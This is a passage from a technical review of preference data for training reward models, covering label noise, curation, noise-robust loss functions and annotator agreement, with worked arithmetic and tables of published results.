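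Results on two automatic benchmarks illustrate the conflict. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 256 answers, and a language model judged the chosen answers. Scores on Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, improved up to about 10 million training pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to look for the best answer from a human perspective, peaked at 600,000 pairs.

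Length does not fully explain these results. When the researchers corrected statistically for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of the subjective tests, but extra training pairs still did not help. They leave the reason open. Forum voters and the test annotators may want different things in ways that nobody has measured, in which case 15 million more forum votes would not help either.

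### Forty million pairs, with and without curation

Liu and colleagues, at the company Skywork, asked whether the labels were the problem with large public datasets. They gathered 40 million pairs, over 99% of which had prompts or answers written by language models, and ended up with 26 million they considered good enough to train on.

The first of two curation stages covered fewer than a million pairs. Annotators checked labels using search engines and language models, with a written guideline for each pair. A group of language models then labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong and looked for more like them. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining millions of labels, and language models settled many of the disputed ones.

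A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. That result alone does not separate curation from size, but the team also ran ablations, experiments that leave out one part of the method at a time, on an early version with 16 million pairs. During the first stage, the average benchmark scores were as follows:

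| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs that passed checks by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Pairs that passed checks with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus the failed pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows, which use nearly the same pairs with different labels, since the last row restores most of the pairs that the checks had removed. Changing the labels raised the score by almost 11 points after eight rounds. Most of that gain came from human guidance, because reversing labels based on model judgments alone brought the score to only 74.5.

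In the second stage, adding another 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point, while adding curated pairs produced the largest gains of the whole process. Just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version, were enough to beat the previous best open model. This is strong evidence for curation, but the other 98% may still have been useful, since scores kept rising as the curated data grew.

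A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the labelling procedure. The same annotators labelled three sets of similar pairs. The starting reward model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them a description of the task and of what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models increased it to 3.2. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is unlikely to be.

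### When the filter becomes the labeller

Filtering preference data with a reward model seems to remove bad pairs, but it also favors pairs that match that model's preferences. Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model to drop forum pairs on which it disagreed with the voters. Filtering raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for StackExchange data. The filter appears to have removed noisy votes from the Quora data.

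The rejected pairs suggest instead that training on the accepted pairs taught the reward model the filter's own preferences. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected, it was right on only 16% to 20% of RewardBench pairs. Reversing its choices would have made it right on 80% to 84%, almost as good as training on the accepted pairs. Random labelling errors could not have produced this result, because the model would have learned nothing consistent from them. But the filter disagreed with the label on every rejected pair, so the model learned the reverse of the filter's preferences.

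Filtering by a reward model therefore amounts to relabelling by that model. The gains on Quora data fit this account. They were large on RewardBench, where the Qwen reward model scored 91.9%, but only two points on Arena votes, where it scored 63.7%. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar check, in which the labels in UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer often disagreed with a specialised reward model. Determining whether the labels or the reward model were right would require a third judge.

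Skywork did have people check randomly sampled pairs from its automatic stage, and they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. This makes it much more likely that the original labels the filter reversed were wrong. Yet Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded pairs were useful and that detailed guidelines can suppress minority preferences. They also suspect that clear labels help so much partly because the benchmarks consist of pairs with clear answers. About three quarters of their data concerned objective questions, and a dataset mostly about matters of taste might gain less from the same treatment.

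### Does quality beat quantity?

Developers often make this claim, but an experiment that tests it has to change one thing at a time. Sets of comparisons can differ in size, in source (the prompts and the models or people that wrote the answers) and in who labelled them, and most studies change at least two of these at once.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
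| Anthropic's early and mixed data | Number of comparisons, training settings | Answers, and perhaps the skill of the crowdworkers | Crowdworkers preferred the policy from mixed data |
| Three forums in WorldPM | Number of pairs, base model | Posts, replies and voters | 69.0% to 84.4% on RewardBench |
| HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF | Base model | Number, prompts, answers and labellers | 88.8% and 73.9% on RewardBench |
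| Skywork's original and corrected labels | Nearly all the pairs | Labels | 72.2 and 83.0 on average |
| Skywork's three ways of labelling | Annotators, kind of pairs | Information and tools | Gains of 0.4, 1.1 and 3.2 points |

The often-cited result that HelpSteer2 outperforms HH-RLHF is the weakest evidence for the claim. The forum experiment is stronger because it rules out dataset size as an explanation, but the forums differ in both their writers and their voters, so StackExchange may have better replies, better voting or both.

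Skywork's corrected labels come closest to a real test of label quality, and the results favour better labels. Over the eight rounds, adding more pairs raised the score by 2.2 points with the original labels and by 10 points with the corrected ones. Better labels made additional data more useful in this experiment, which suggests that quality and quantity should not be treated as alternatives.

The effect of the number of comparisons is easier to isolate in a simulation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, one gold reward model labelled every pair, so the steady gains came from more data alone. But the dataset grew by adding prompts, from two in the smallest version to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons of answers to the same two prompts would probably have helped far less.

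Some studies find that training on a small part of a dataset works as well as training on all of it. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model that judged answers using written criteria improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then levelled off, even with 20,000. The researchers attribute this to the criteria, which leave the model much less to learn from examples. An ordinary reward model has to work out the criteria from the comparisons, so it may need far more of them.

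*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a more direct test, using one set of human labels throughout. The researchers selected the 10% of prompts on which predicted preferences varied most from one pair of answers to another, and trained a policy only on those with DPO. It won 37.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while a policy trained on the full dataset peaked at 36.5%. The difference is well within the sampling error of a test with 805 questions, so the two policies did about equally well. It is less clear how much the selection contributed, since the curves for HH-RLHF suggest that a random tenth of a repetitive dataset can also provide most of the benefit of the full dataset. Still, the method needs only a reward model's predictions, so a developer could choose the prompts before paying anyone to label them.

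## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Skywork's reward model gained almost 11 points when it was trained on nearly the same pairs with corrected labels. The harm from wrong labels depends on how the errors arise. More labels can make up for random errors, which mostly waste data. But when annotators share an error, it does not cancel out, and more labels from the same people only reinforce it.

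### The arithmetic of random flips

Random errors affect the test as well as the training. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in a share q of all pairs, and a share e of the test labels point the wrong way. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = 0.5 + (q − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

When the label error rate e is 0.25, a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs scores only 65% against those labels, and a perfect model scores 75%. The errors multiply the first model's lead over chance by 1 − 2e, which is one half here, so the lead falls from 30 points to 15.

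The same factor appears in training. Count each label as +1 if the annotator chose answer A and −1 if the annotator chose B. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the labels average 0.4. Flipping a random quarter of them lowers the average to 0.2. Single labels still scatter about as widely as before, and the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. To detect a signal half as strong with the same certainty, the model therefore needs four times as many labels. For any flip rate, the number of labels has to grow by a factor of

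1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Flip rate | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Labels needed, relative to none wrong | The same factor in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 37% | 0.26 | 14.8 | 3.9 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 | 6.6 |

If accuracy rises one to two points with each doubling of the number of labels, as in the early studies, a flip rate of 25% lowers true accuracy by two to four points, and a rate of 37% lowers it by four to eight. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers on about 37% of pairs, so the higher rate applies if the researchers' labels are treated as correct.

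The rule assumes that labels on all pairs are equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. It also assumes that correct labels vary widely, which is roughly true when annotators are divided. If they mostly agree, errors add relatively more variation, and more labels are needed to make up for them. At a flip rate of 25%, the exact factor is 4.6 for a pair that splits annotators 70 to 30, and 5.7 for one that splits them 80 to 20.

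A wrong label is worse than a missing one. By this rule, 1,000 comparisons with 250 wrong labels are about as useful as 250 clean comparisons, while deleting the wrong ones would leave 750 clean ones.

### Flipping labels on purpose

The experiment in which Shen and colleagues swapped chosen and rejected answers provides a test of the rule. With 30% of labels flipped, reward models trained on their four datasets kept these shares of their original accuracy:

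| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The percentages of accuracy kept understate the loss, because random guessing is right 50% of the time, which is already 71% of an accuracy of 70%. A model that started at 70% and kept 95% of that would score 66.5%, losing less than a fifth of its lead over chance. One that kept 79% would score 55%, losing about three quarters of its lead.

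The added flips fell on labels that already contained errors. A label ends up wrong if exactly one of the two errors hits it, so flip rates a and b combine to

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

If 16% of the original labels were careless mistakes, flipping a random 30% of all the labels raises the error rate to 36%. By the rule, training then needs 13.5 times as many labels as it would with no errors. The original mistakes account for a factor of 2.2 and the added flips for a factor of 6.25. These factors multiply because the signal left after an original error rate a and a flip rate b is (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). The rule's prediction for the added flips is therefore the same however noisy the original data was.

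A factor of 6.25 is 2.6 doublings. At one to two percentage points per doubling, a reward model that starts at 70% accuracy should lose 2.6 to 5.3 points and keep 92% to 96% of its accuracy. All eight results for UltraFeedback and LMSYS fall in that range. On SafeRLHF, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, so a reward model should lose more and keep 82% to 91% of its accuracy. The measured values are slightly higher, at 85% to 94%.

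HH-RLHF did worse than predicted, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did much worse. Model size alone cannot explain the Llama 2 result, since the chat version is the same size and kept 93%. Each combination has only one result, so one unlucky training run could also have produced the outlier.

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models are unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. "Unaffected" is too strong for several of these results, but the curve has the shape the rule predicts. Under the rule, offsetting a rise in flipped labels from zero to 30% takes 2.6 doublings of the number of labels, and a further rise to 45% takes four more.

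### Smaller gaps, same order

The models kept most of their accuracy because random flips shrink score gaps without reversing them. If annotators prefer A with probability p, flips change the share of labels in favour of A to

e + (1 − 2e)p

If e is below one half, this share is above 50% whenever p is. If 30% of labels are flipped, a pair for which 95% of annotators would prefer A gets 68% of its labels for A. A reward model that fits those labels will score the two answers 0.76 points apart instead of 3. A gap of 1 shrinks to 0.37, and even a unanimous preference produces a gap of only 0.85. The smaller gaps change PPO's updates without affecting the reward model's accuracy.

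As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities gathered around 50% on every dataset. This happened soonest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, which suggests that their original labels were noisier.

Flipping labels even improved one measure, the expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions by their probability and compares each group's average probability with how often the predicted answer was the better one. For UltraFeedback, the error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The original reward model was overconfident, and the noise lowered its confidence. This is no reason to add noise, because a model that gave both answers in every pair a 50% chance would have no calibration error but could not tell which answer was better.

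### Wrong strength and wrong direction

Some datasets also record how much better an answer is, and errors of strength turn out to be far less harmful than errors of direction. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used HelpSteer2 labels on a seven-step scale, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, learned where on the range of score gaps each step begins and ends. They corrupted the training labels in two ways and tested on RewardBench:

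| Corruption of training labels | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| 25% replaced at random | 93.0 | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| 50% replaced at random | 89.4 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 61.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% replaced at random | 87.2 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| 100% replaced at random | 54.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 | 53.2 |
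| 100% moved by one step | 95.5 | 69.3 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 84.6 |

A label replaced at random is right half the time, so replacing half the labels is equivalent to flipping 25% of them and leaves half the signal. Replacing three quarters is equivalent to flipping 37.5%, and 16 times as many pairs are then needed to match clean data. A training set of 8,677 such pairs is therefore equivalent to only about 540 clean ones. The reward model still averaged 72.2, well above chance.

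Moderate noise lowered scores least on safety and most on difficult chat and reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences are clearer, so more of the signal survives. These differences between categories are rough, since the reasoning score rose from 61.9 to 72.4 when the share of random labels went from 50% to 75%, which can only be variation between runs. The paper's claim that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline holds on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where the average went from 65.4 to 65.5, but not on RewardBench, where it fell by almost four points.

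Moving every label by one step did no measurable harm. Each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no common direction, although Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic, like that from an annotator who misjudges how strong a preference is. One step also could not reverse a preference, since "slightly better" became either "better" or "about equal". The experiment shows that reward models tolerate imprecise ratings of strength, but it does not test annotators who share a bias.

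### Errors on close pairs

Real annotators make more mistakes when two answers are almost equally good. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, simulated this pattern in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. A gold reward model scored both answers, and the simulated annotator chose the better one with probability σ(β × score difference), where β is the annotator's skill, not the KL penalty. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the error rate from 5% to 38%.

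Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on top of fixed language-model representations and judged each by the gold score of the answer it ranked highest out of 500. Some used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and others were plain classifiers trained to predict from a single answer whether it had won its comparison. With 40,000 labels, the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' scores fell less as errors increased. When β was fixed at 1 and the number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifiers did better at every size and improved more steadily as labels were added. It is uncertain whether these results carry over to reward models trained by updating the whole language model, which is how most developers train theirs.

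Even at a 38% error rate, enough labels with errors of this kind would recover the right order of the answers. The simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with every score multiplied by β. A less skilled annotator has a lower β, which shrinks all the gaps between scores, but is still at least slightly more likely to choose the better answer in every pair.

The choice of pairs also affects how many labels are wrong. When Sun and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt and compared the two in the middle of the ranking, the resulting reward models often failed to improve the chosen answers. Comparing the best with the worst worked much better. Randomly drawn pairs, the usual choice in practice, had score differences about as small as those of the middle pairs. Comparing answers to different prompts gave larger differences and better reward models, but it requires annotators to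 judge questions such as whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

### Errors that do not average out

Random flips and close calls have in common that the right answer still gets most of the labels. This fails when something about a pair leads most annotators astray. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected training loss with an error rate ρ(x) that depends on the example x:

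expected loss = average over x of [(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the right label + ρ(x) × loss on a wrong label]

Where ρ(x) is above one half, the second term dominates, and training lowers the loss by learning the wrong answer.

For example, suppose annotators choose the wrong answer 5% of the time on nine out of ten pairs. In the remaining pairs, the longer answer contains a false claim that is tedious to check, and 60% of annotators choose it. The overall error rate is 10.5%. If those errors were random, 1.6 times as many labels would be needed under the rule, and with enough labels a reward model could get every pair right. With the actual errors, the model learns to score the answer with the false claim higher in those pairs, so its true accuracy cannot exceed 90%, even with unlimited labels.

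Testing on labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem. The reward model that learned their mistake matches 91.5% of their labels, while a perfect one matches only 89.5%, so selecting reward models by held-out accuracy would favour the worse one. Detecting the mistake requires labels that don't share the bias, such as those from an annotator with time to check the claim.

### How noisy are real datasets?

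Nobody knows the flip rate of a public preference dataset, because nobody has the correct labels. Pan and colleagues estimated error rates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained classifier's predictions contradict:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
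| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 47.8% |

Differences in care alone can't explain the large gap between the first three datasets and the last two. Pan and colleagues treat preference learning as scoring single answers. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings for single answers, so a classifier can often predict from an answer's text whether its rating is high. HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two answers won, which often can't be predicted from one answer's text because it also depends on the other answer. For these two datasets, the flagged share probably reflects how hard it is to guess a winner without seeing the loser more than how many comparisons are reversed.

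By the formula for measured accuracy, too, 39% cannot be a rate of random flips. If 39% of test labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them. Anthropic's reward models matched about 72% of held-out choices on the helpfulness data, so at most 28% of those labels can be random flips. The 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is above that limit, so it cannot all be random error, and the factor of 15 from the rule does not apply to it.

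Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made a different estimate in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores for every pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, so the rejected answer scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label. The average gap was −5.86 for a pair about how to study for a test, 0.003 for a pair of near-identical questions about running, and 9.16 for a pair in which refusing to give a singer's home address scored higher than supplying one.

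To check these votes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. So the reward models and GPT-4 mostly reject the same human labels in the lowest group. But the reward models learned from the majority of crowdworkers, and GPT-4's labels may reflect some of the same preferences, so a negative gap can also come from an annotator whose preferences are unusual but genuine.

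### Dropping or reversing suspicious labels

Wang and colleagues then sorted the data by average gap, split it into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest 20% of the data did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next 20% scored about 50%. Reversing the labels of the lowest 20% made them useful training data. This result follows partly from the method, because Wang and colleagues selected the pairs for contradicting what their reward models had learned. The same is true of the result for the forum pairs that a Qwen reward model had rejected.

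The rule for random flips gives an idea of how reliable the detection has to be. Take 1,000 labels of which 250 are wrong, and a method that flags 250 as suspicious:

| Share of flagged labels that are really wrong | Leave them | Drop them | Reverse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 333 | 250 |
| 68% | 250 | 465 | 465 |
| 84% | 250 | 599 | 706 |
| 100% | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Each entry is the number of clean labels with the same value. Reversing the flagged labels is better than dropping them if more than about 68% of them are wrong. The 84% row uses the rate at which GPT-4 contradicted the labels in the lowest group of Wang and colleagues' validation set. These figures assume that the flagging method's mistakes are random. If it keeps flagging the same kind of minority preference, reversing those labels removes that preference from the data.

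The measured gain from correcting preference labels depends on which labels are used to test the reward model. On the original validation set, the ordinary reward model at first did better than the ones Wang and colleagues trained on reversed or softened labels. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated, while the models trained on corrected labels were more stable and did better overall. In GPT-4's evaluations, policies trained with these models improved clearly on harmful prompts and less on helpful ones.

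### Changing the loss

Other remedies keep every label and change how strongly the model reacts to it. Write Δ for the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, so that the ordinary loss is −log σ(Δ). Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + αΔ

The added term penalises large gaps, so the best gap is finite even if every label favours the same answer. With α at 0.1, for instance, that gap is 2.2. Smoothing keeps a model from memorising wrong labels with great confidence, but it adds to the shrinkage that flips cause.

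Robust DPO, which Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, credit to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), corrects in the opposite direction. If the flip rate e is known, one can combine the loss for the observed label with the loss for its reverse so that the errors cancel on average:

loss = [−(1 − e) log σ(Δ) + e log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e) = −log σ(Δ) − eΔ / (1 − 2e)

The average of this loss over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss over correct ones. In DPO, Δ is β times the difference between the two answers' log ratios. The correction restores the size of the gaps but not the lost information, because it multiplies the remaining scatter along with the signal. The model therefore still needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The extra term also keeps lowering the loss as the gaps grow, which makes it easier for the model to memorise single labels.

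A third option, called forward correction, builds the flips into the predicted probability:

loss = −log[e + (1 − 2e)σ(Δ)]

The practical difference lies in how hard a single label pulls on the scores. With α and e both at 0.2, the pull towards a larger gap is:

| Loss | Model strongly agrees with the label (Δ = 3) | Model strongly disagrees (Δ = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 |
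| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| Forward correction | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Forward correction gives almost no weight to a label when the model confidently predicts the opposite. This is useful if the model is right but harmful if it has already learned a shared mistake. All three formulas use a single error rate for the whole dataset, so they cannot correct errors concentrated in certain kinds of pair.

### How much the corrections recover

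The available figures favour methods that judge each label separately. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and compared 15 existing corrections with their own, SelectiveRM. Their method matches each label with predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst, up to the estimated share of errors. They measured R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that a model explains:

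| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 20% flips | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction, 20% flips | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| SelectiveRM, 20% flips | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |
| SelectiveRM, 5% flips | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.791 |

With 20% flips, SelectiveRM closed 76% to 87% of the gap between no correction and its own result with 5% flips. Forward correction closed 10% to 18%. This measure is optimistic for SelectiveRM, because the comparison has no uncorrected model trained on clean labels, and the method may help even without flips. Undoing the shrinkage also raises R². On evenly divided labels, a model that ranked every answer correctly but predicted 80% instead of 100% and 20% instead of 0% would have an R² of only 0.84, although it would be perfect for best-of-n sampling.

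In Cho and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback's original labels, policies trained with label-smoothed DPO did worse than those trained with ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. If only about 6% of those labels are wrong, there are few errors for smoothing to compensate for.

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, treats each label as a mixture of three cases: correct, reversed or a tie. During training, it compares each pair's current Δ with the recent average. A pair far above the average counts mostly as correct, one far below mostly as reversed, and one in between partly as a tie. The loss uses these proportions to weight an ordinary update, an update in the opposite direction and a penalty on large gaps. To keep early mistakes from compounding, training starts with ordinary DPO and applies corrections only where one case clearly dominates.

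The researchers flipped between 5% and 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies on them, and compared each policy with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's policy won 62% of comparisons, down from 67% with no added flips. ROPO, which filters out suspicious pairs, won 57%, and the four other methods won between 27% and 39%. The paper calls one of the four "rDPO" but cites Park and colleagues (2024) for it, so it may not be Robust DPO. The test had only 80 questions, which gives a standard error of more than five points.

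PLC-DPO's advantage may not come only from repairing wrong labels, since it also clearly beat ordinary DPO on unaltered data. In a diagnostic with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the researchers flipped only 5% of the labels, but the method gave the reversed case an average weight of 27%. Still, the reversed case seems to matter. On the original labels, the full method won an average of 59% of comparisons across four benchmarks, compared with 52% without the reversed case and 53% for a version that only gave doubtful pairs less weight.

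## Annotator agreement, repeated labels and expertise

Developers can correct wrong labels afterwards, or they can pay for better ones from the start by training and supervising annotators, asking several people about the same pair, or hiring experts. These measures take money that could buy more comparisons. For training data, the evidence mostly favours labelling many pairs once over labelling fewer pairs several times. The case for experts is harder to judge, because researchers have often measured how well experts agree but rarely how their labels affect a reward model.

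### Closely supervised annotators

Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care over their labels. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early annotators before writing the instructions. New annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers rejected those who were too slow or too rarely agreed with them. Before each comparison, annotators wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Each annotator also got 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and dismiss the weakest.

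| Who agreed with whom | On which pairs | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | Summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% (± 2) |
| Two researchers | The same kind of pairs | 73% (± 4) |
| Annotator and researcher | Whole training set, estimated | 73% (± 3) |
| Two annotators | Training set | 72% |
| Majority of three annotators and researcher | Training pairs with enough shared labels | 77%, against 72% for one annotator |
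| Two researchers who had discussed the pairs | Not specified | About 95% |

In the first two rows, annotators agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the difference is within the margin of error. Difficulty strongly affected agreement between annotators and researchers, which ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. The jump to 95% after discussion suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something, although people may also give way to each other when they discuss a case.

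### Lightly vetted crowdworkers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach and let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They chose which workers to keep by spot-checking their writing, guessing that people who write well also judge answers well. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked one. As a result, the workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

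Anthropic's agreement rate is 13 points above chance, compared with 23 for OpenAI's training set. If the researchers' choices are treated as correct, then under the rule for random errors one of OpenAI's labels is as informative as about three of Anthropic's, since (23/13)² is 3.1. The comparison is rough, because judging open-ended conversation depends more on taste than judging summaries does.

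The labels still produced a usable reward model. On the roughly 320 pairs that the researchers labelled, the largest model agreed with them slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on crowdworkers' labels. We would expect this if many individual labelling errors average out. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, Anthropic's reward models chose the better answer 86% of the time, while another team reported an average human score of 75%.

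Some errors did not average out. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. On the separate test, the reward model made three very confident mistakes, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the preferred answer gave the wrong number of electors in a US presidential election. The researchers had written that answer, so the model may also have failed because its training data contained nothing similar.

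### Why removing weak labels did not help

When Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve their dataset by removing its worst labels, the reward model generally became less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

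This follows from the rule for random errors, which says that a set of labels is worth its size times the square of its signal, where the signal is 2p − 1 for annotators who are right with probability p. Suppose one group of annotators is right 85% of the time (a signal of 0.7), another is right 65% of the time (a signal of 0.3), and each provides 1,000 labels. The first group's labels alone are worth 1,000 × 0.7² = 490 perfect labels. Together, the two groups' labels have an average signal of 0.5 and are worth 2,000 × 0.5² = 500. Dropping the weaker group therefore changes the value of the dataset very little, but the developer has still paid for the 1,000 unused labels. In general, adding a few weak labels helps as long as their signal is more than half that of the rest. If the existing labels are right 73% of the time, a few more labels help if they come from an annotator who is right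 more than about 62% of the time.

Weighting each label in proportion to its annotator's signal works better than dropping labels, and makes the same 2,000 labels worth 580. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a similar method, which estimates each annotator's reliability during training. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, it rated most of them as reliable and gave less weight to a minority. The resulting policies did better on AlpacaEval than policies trained with ordinary DPO. However, such a method can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes, so it gives less weight to both.

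NVIDIA filters much more heavily. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept the three most similar ratings out of up to five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) filtered comparisons of the same answers in a similar way. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Also dropping pairs with an average preference near zero, another 22%, raised it to 0.878.

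Much of that rise comes from the procedure itself. When five annotators choose between two answers, at least three always choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement even if all five had chosen at random. The effect is weaker on a scale with more steps, but a high kappa after this kind of filtering is still poor evidence that the labels are right.

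### Three labels on one pair

Majority voting removes errors without discarding pairs. In the summarisation study, it raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right and annotators made independent errors, a majority of three would do better than that:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

The missing four points could mean that annotators share some errors, or that some pairs have no clear answer. But the researchers sometimes disagreed with each other, so they were not always right either. Suppose annotators and researchers each independently pick the better summary 83% of the time. Any two of them would then agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three annotators would match a researcher on 78%, which is close enough to the observed 77% that this explanation can't be ruled out. If evenly split pairs were the only source of disagreement, the majority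 would have matched a researcher on only 72%, so on most disputed pairs one summary was probably more popular.

Even so, taking the majority of three labels is an inefficient way to produce training data. It raises the lead over chance from 22 percentage points to 27, so a majority label is worth (27/22)² = 1.5 single labels but requires three. Mistakes by the researchers shrink both leads by the same factor, so they don't change this ratio. Even with fully independent errors, a majority of three is never worth more than 2.25 single labels, because it treats a unanimous vote the same as a two-to-one split.

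This calculation assumes that new pairs cost nothing apart from the label. If someone has to write a difficult prompt, or an agent has to work for hours to produce each answer, relabeling an existing pair avoids that expense. When a majority label is worth 1.5 single labels, repeated labels are better value once producing a pair costs more than about three labels.

### Where repeated labels pay

Repeated labels make more sense in test sets than in training sets. A single wrong label has little effect among thousands in training, but in a test it marks a correct reward model as wrong. Developers who only want to rank two reward models could still use many single labels, since each wrong label would again have little effect on the result. But they usually also want to know how often a model is right and to examine its individual failures, which requires each label to be reliable. Repeating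 test labels is also easier to justify because developers can reuse them for every later model.

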